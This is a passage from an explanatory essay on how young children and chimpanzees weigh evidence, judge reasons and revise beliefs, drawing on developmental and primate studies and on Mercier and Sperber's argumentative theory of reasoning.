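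Neither the children nor the animals followed the reliable person more than the unreliable one. They followed both less in later trials, which may mean that they had become unsure of people's signals in general. The result doesn't support the mechanism at the age when Melis and Blakey would most like to find it, but it isn't strong evidence against the mechanism either. There were only two screens and the unreliable person was right half the time, so subjects who followed that person would do as well as if they had guessed.

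Older children also have to decide what to do when signs of reliability conflict with each other. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested 96 children aged four and five. Half of them watched videos in which one woman made true statements about familiar animals while shrugging and saying "I guess", and another confidently made false ones, such as that whales live in the ground. The two women then disagreed about animals that the children didn't know, with the first still hesitant and the second still confident. The other half of the children saw only these disagreements.

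| Children | Share of answers that agreed with the confident woman |
|---|---|
| Had not seen the earlier videos | 59 per cent |
| Had seen them, younger half (up to 5 years 1 month) | 49 per cent |
| Had seen them, older half (from 5 years 2 months) | 32 per cent |

The younger children seem to have been swayed by both confidence and accuracy, while the older ones gave more weight to accuracy. Poor memory probably doesn't explain the difference, because most children of both ages could say which woman had been right. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues suggest that the younger children either didn't know that accuracy is the better guide or knew it and found confidence hard to ignore. An earlier study they describe found that even adults relied too much on a witness's confidence when they had something else to think about. The age groups had only 24 children each and the overall preference for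 the accurate woman was slight, so the exact percentages may not replicate.

### Judging reasons and proposing tests

Children can choose between speakers by their track records without considering the reasons the speakers give. In a 2014 study, Hugo Mercier, Stéphane Bernard and Fabrice Clément used circular reasons to test whether young children do consider reasons. "The dog went left because it went left" only repeats the claim, whereas "because I saw it go left" supports it. Children aged three, four and five all preferred a claim with a good reason to one with a circular reason. The four- and five-year-olds also preferred a claim with a circular reason to one with no reason, but the three-year-olds and adults did not. The older children may have taken the speaker's "because" as a sign of authority. So three-year-olds can tell some good reasons from bad ones, years before they can give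 good reasons for their own beliefs.

By four or five, children can also respond when somebody criticizes their reason for a belief. Blakey and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Hannah Schleihauf and her colleagues in which children of this age changed their minds more often after learning that their reason was bad, and kept their belief more often after learning that it was good. The experiment doesn't show whether children need language to do this, because they received the criticism in words.

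Asking a child for her reasons could help her find the truth if it led her to look for better evidence. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard (2024) tested this with 174 Norwegian children aged four to seven. An adult made four surprising claims, for example that the smallest of three rocks was much heavier than the other two. The children said whether they believed each claim and how sure they were, and half also had to say why. The children then said whether they wanted to find out if the claim was true, and how they would do it. The best way to test the claim about the rocks was to compare the weights of all three.

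Older children were more sceptical, gave more plausible reasons and proposed better tests. Asking children for reasons had no effect on the tests they proposed. Children who gave plausible reasons, such as that big things are usually heavier, did propose better tests, but among the 35 children in the first analysis this link was too weak to separate from the effect of age. When the researchers included children who had proposed no test, which raised the number to 65 or 86 depending on whom they counted, the link remained after allowing for age.

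Hermansen and colleagues conclude that children test a claim well when they understand why they doubt it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers hadn't planned these larger analyses, and a child who speaks fluently would be better at both explaining doubts and proposing tests. They tried to allow for fluency by checking whether children could pick a good test from three options, and 82 per cent did so at least once in three attempts. But a child who guessed would do so 70 per cent of the time, so the check was a weak measure of children's understanding of tests.

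Younger children can look for evidence in the right place without understanding their own doubts. Hermansen and colleagues describe an experiment by Elizabeth Lapidow and others with four- and five-year-olds. The children said they were about equally confident that a shape was behind a window whether they could see all of it, part of it or none of it. But when they could explore a window, they mostly chose the one where the shape was completely hidden.

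Reflection may therefore help with harder tests, where a child has to work out what would settle the question. In one experiment with children aged four to seven, some heard that the smallest of five Russian dolls was the heaviest, while others heard what they expected. The first group was more likely to pick up the smallest and largest dolls, but only the six- and seven-year-olds picked up both at once to compare them.

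### Five experiments with chimpanzees

Chimpanzees can't state reasons or ask for them, so any ability they have to assess evidence must come from something other than language. Schleihauf, the Berkeley psychologist Jan Engelmann and their colleagues tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes the five experiments, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each. The researchers hid food in one of several boxes and gave the animals clues. According to IFLScience, the strongest clue was seeing the food, followed by hearing it rattle and then by traces of food near a box.

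In the first two experiments, each chimpanzee chose between two boxes after a clue that favoured one of them, then chose again after a clue that favoured the other. The chimpanzees changed their choice much more often when the weaker clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an account of a talk about the project, gives a sample of 15 animals for these experiments. In both, a difference this large in how often they changed their choice would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

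An animal that simply went to the box with the strongest clue would pass these tests. In the third experiment, a chimpanzee heard a rattle in one of three boxes, saw food in another and got no clue about the third. The researchers then took away the box with the visible food. Most chimpanzees chose the box that had rattled, so they had remembered the weaker clue even while they had a stronger one for another box.

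In the fourth experiment, the researchers first repeated a weak clue for the chimpanzees, for example by shaking the same box again. They then gave the same animals a new kind of clue, such as the sight of another piece of food dropping into the box. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often after the new clue than after the repeated one. They seem to have recognized that a second shake gave them no new information.

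The fifth experiment had 22 chimpanzees, according to the account of the talk. In one version, a chimpanzee heard a box rattle and chose it over a box with a weaker clue. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, so the noise no longer suggested food, or a leaf, which couldn't have. In the other version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either that it was a picture of an apple on a screen or that the screen was clear. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture, and the effect was about equally strong in both versions.

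Engelmann told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases and that about 18 of 20 animals fitted the pattern. IFLScience reports that they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other, or 67 to 75 per cent of the time. They were far from perfect by either figure, but the results don't depend on one or two clever animals.

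### What the chimpanzees must have been doing

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* compares the animals' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. To see how such a model works, suppose food is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and that a box with food in it is four times as likely to rattle as an empty one and twice as likely to have crumbs beside it.

1. Box A rattles and box B has crumbs beside it. The odds are four to two in favour of A, whichever clue comes first.
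2. The experimenter shakes box A again. It was bound to rattle again whatever is in it, so the odds don't change.
3. The experimenter takes a stone out of box A. The stone would have rattled wherever the food was, so the noise no longer favours A. Only the crumbs count, and the odds become two to one in favour of B.
4. If a leaf comes out instead, the noise still needs explaining and the odds stay in favour of A.

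Simpler rules can account for some of the experiments. The table shows which rules predict what most chimpanzees did.

| Rule | Weak and strong clues in either order | Best box removed | Repeated or new clue | Stone or leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest clue | no | yes | no | no |
| Count the clues for each box | no | yes | no | no |
| Follow the strongest clue | yes | yes | only if the new clue is the strongest | no |
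| Add up the different clues by strength | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Do the same, but drop a clue when something else explains it | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Engelmann himself thinks that many animals would pass the first two experiments. The fifth is the most informative. The leaf shows that chimpanzees don't just avoid a box when something inedible comes out of it. And because the stone appeared after the animals had chosen, they were giving up a conclusion they had already acted on. They did so because they had learned something about the noise it was based on, much as the girl would if she began to doubt the biscuits. A running tally of which clues have led to food wouldn't produce this.

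The researchers conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence reflectively. Engelmann phrases the animal's thought as "this defeats my evidence". But the calculation uses only possibilities about what is in the boxes and what makes a noise, with no step about evidence or belief. A chimpanzee could think "that noise was food", see the stone, and think "that noise was a stone". It would have replaced one belief about the world with another, as the child does when she finds her toy box empty, and the rest of its reasoning would follow from what it remembers about the crumbs.

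The same point applies to Melis and Blakey's claim that undermining defeaters call for reflection. The traffic warden's warning about the stranger can work in the same way, if the listener thinks that a liar would have said the same thing wherever the post office was. This requires an idea of lying, which is much more demanding than an idea of rattling stones. But in both cases the creature needs to think about what causes what, and may not need the concept of evidence.

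The fifth experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees remember the evidence behind their conclusions and drop a conclusion when its evidence fails. It is weaker evidence that they understand that evidence as a reason for the conclusion. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds at Johns Hopkins University and didn't take part in the research, says it is unclear how chimpanzees could represent such thoughts without language, and that they may think mainly in pictures. He agrees with the researchers that simple, emotional reactions can't explain the results.

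Two other studies suggest that apes know when they might be wrong. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The animals took the offer more often if they hadn't seen where the food went. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) showed apes and children two boxes, each with a reward inside. Lenses in the boxes' windows made a reward look larger from one side than from another. When a second view conflicted with their first choice, apes and five-year-olds looked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds, who could already talk, didn't.

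### Reasoning as argument

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the French cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that philosophers have misunderstood what reasons are for, and that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves and convince one another. They think it is poorly suited to helping individuals reach the truth alone, because people usually reach a conclusion by intuition, then look for reasons in its favour and settle for weak ones. This is a fault in an investigator but useful to someone who wants to persuade. On their account, people should be better at judging others' reasons than their own, because a speaker may mislead them.

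There is good evidence for this difference. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. The researchers later showed each person one of their own explanations as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong.

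People also reason better in groups than alone. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave 143 American students a well-known problem about testing a rule. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule says that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test it, one should turn over the E and the 7. Most people turn over the E, but many also turn over the 4, which can't refute the rule. Nine per cent of the students who worked alone solved the problem, compared with 75 per cent of the groups of five or six. Moshman and Geil attributed the groups' success to discussion rather than to members copying one another.

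If Mercier and Sperber are right, people seldom first reach true beliefs through reasons. Reasons help later, when people with different beliefs exchange them and keep the better ones. Someone who thinks alone, or only with people who agree with her, may collect more and more reasons for a mistake. Hermansen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Deanna Kuhn and Jared Katz that children who repeatedly explain their existing theories become more committed to them. Asking a child why she believes something could therefore make her more confident but no more accurate.

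The theory also predicts that chimpanzees can't reason, since they don't argue. Mercier and Sperber can say that the chimpanzees in the fifth experiment weren't reasoning in the theory's sense, because drawing a conclusion about a noise doesn't involve giving or judging reasons. But if dropping a clue counts as judging a reason, animals could judge reasons before anyone could argue, and argument would have made use of an older ability. Schleihauf favours a view like this. She told Scientific American that chimpanzees and people both revise their beliefs, but that people are special because "we give and ask for reasons".

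The evidence about how chimpanzees respond to disagreement is mixed. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes another of O'Madagain and colleagues' experiments, in which a partner pointed to a different box from the one the subject had chosen. Children of both ages checked again, but chimpanzees ignored the partner. In the newer experiment that the talk describes, 22 chimpanzees could see whether a competitor had chosen on the basis of evidence. They changed their minds more often when the competitor had evidence and they had none than when they had evidence and the competitor had none. This result only just reached statistical significance. If it is right, chimpanzees can use another animal's choice as a clue to what that animal has seen, although they can't ask it what it saw.

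Paulson's dissertation, *Epistemic Reasons & Cognitive Self-Monitoring* (2024), proposes that adults check their own thinking by simulating an argument with somebody else. This would explain why a person can find faults in her own view by imagining a critic. It would also mean that children learn to reflect largely by taking part in arguments, whereas Melis and Blakey suggest that they learn by correcting their own mistakes. Both accounts could be true if a child first learns to distrust a bad source and later learns from other people to question herself.

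People arguing in a group can draw only on evidence and objections that at least one of them already has. If every forager in a valley believes a dark berry is safe, they will give each other reasons to eat it until one of them gets sick.
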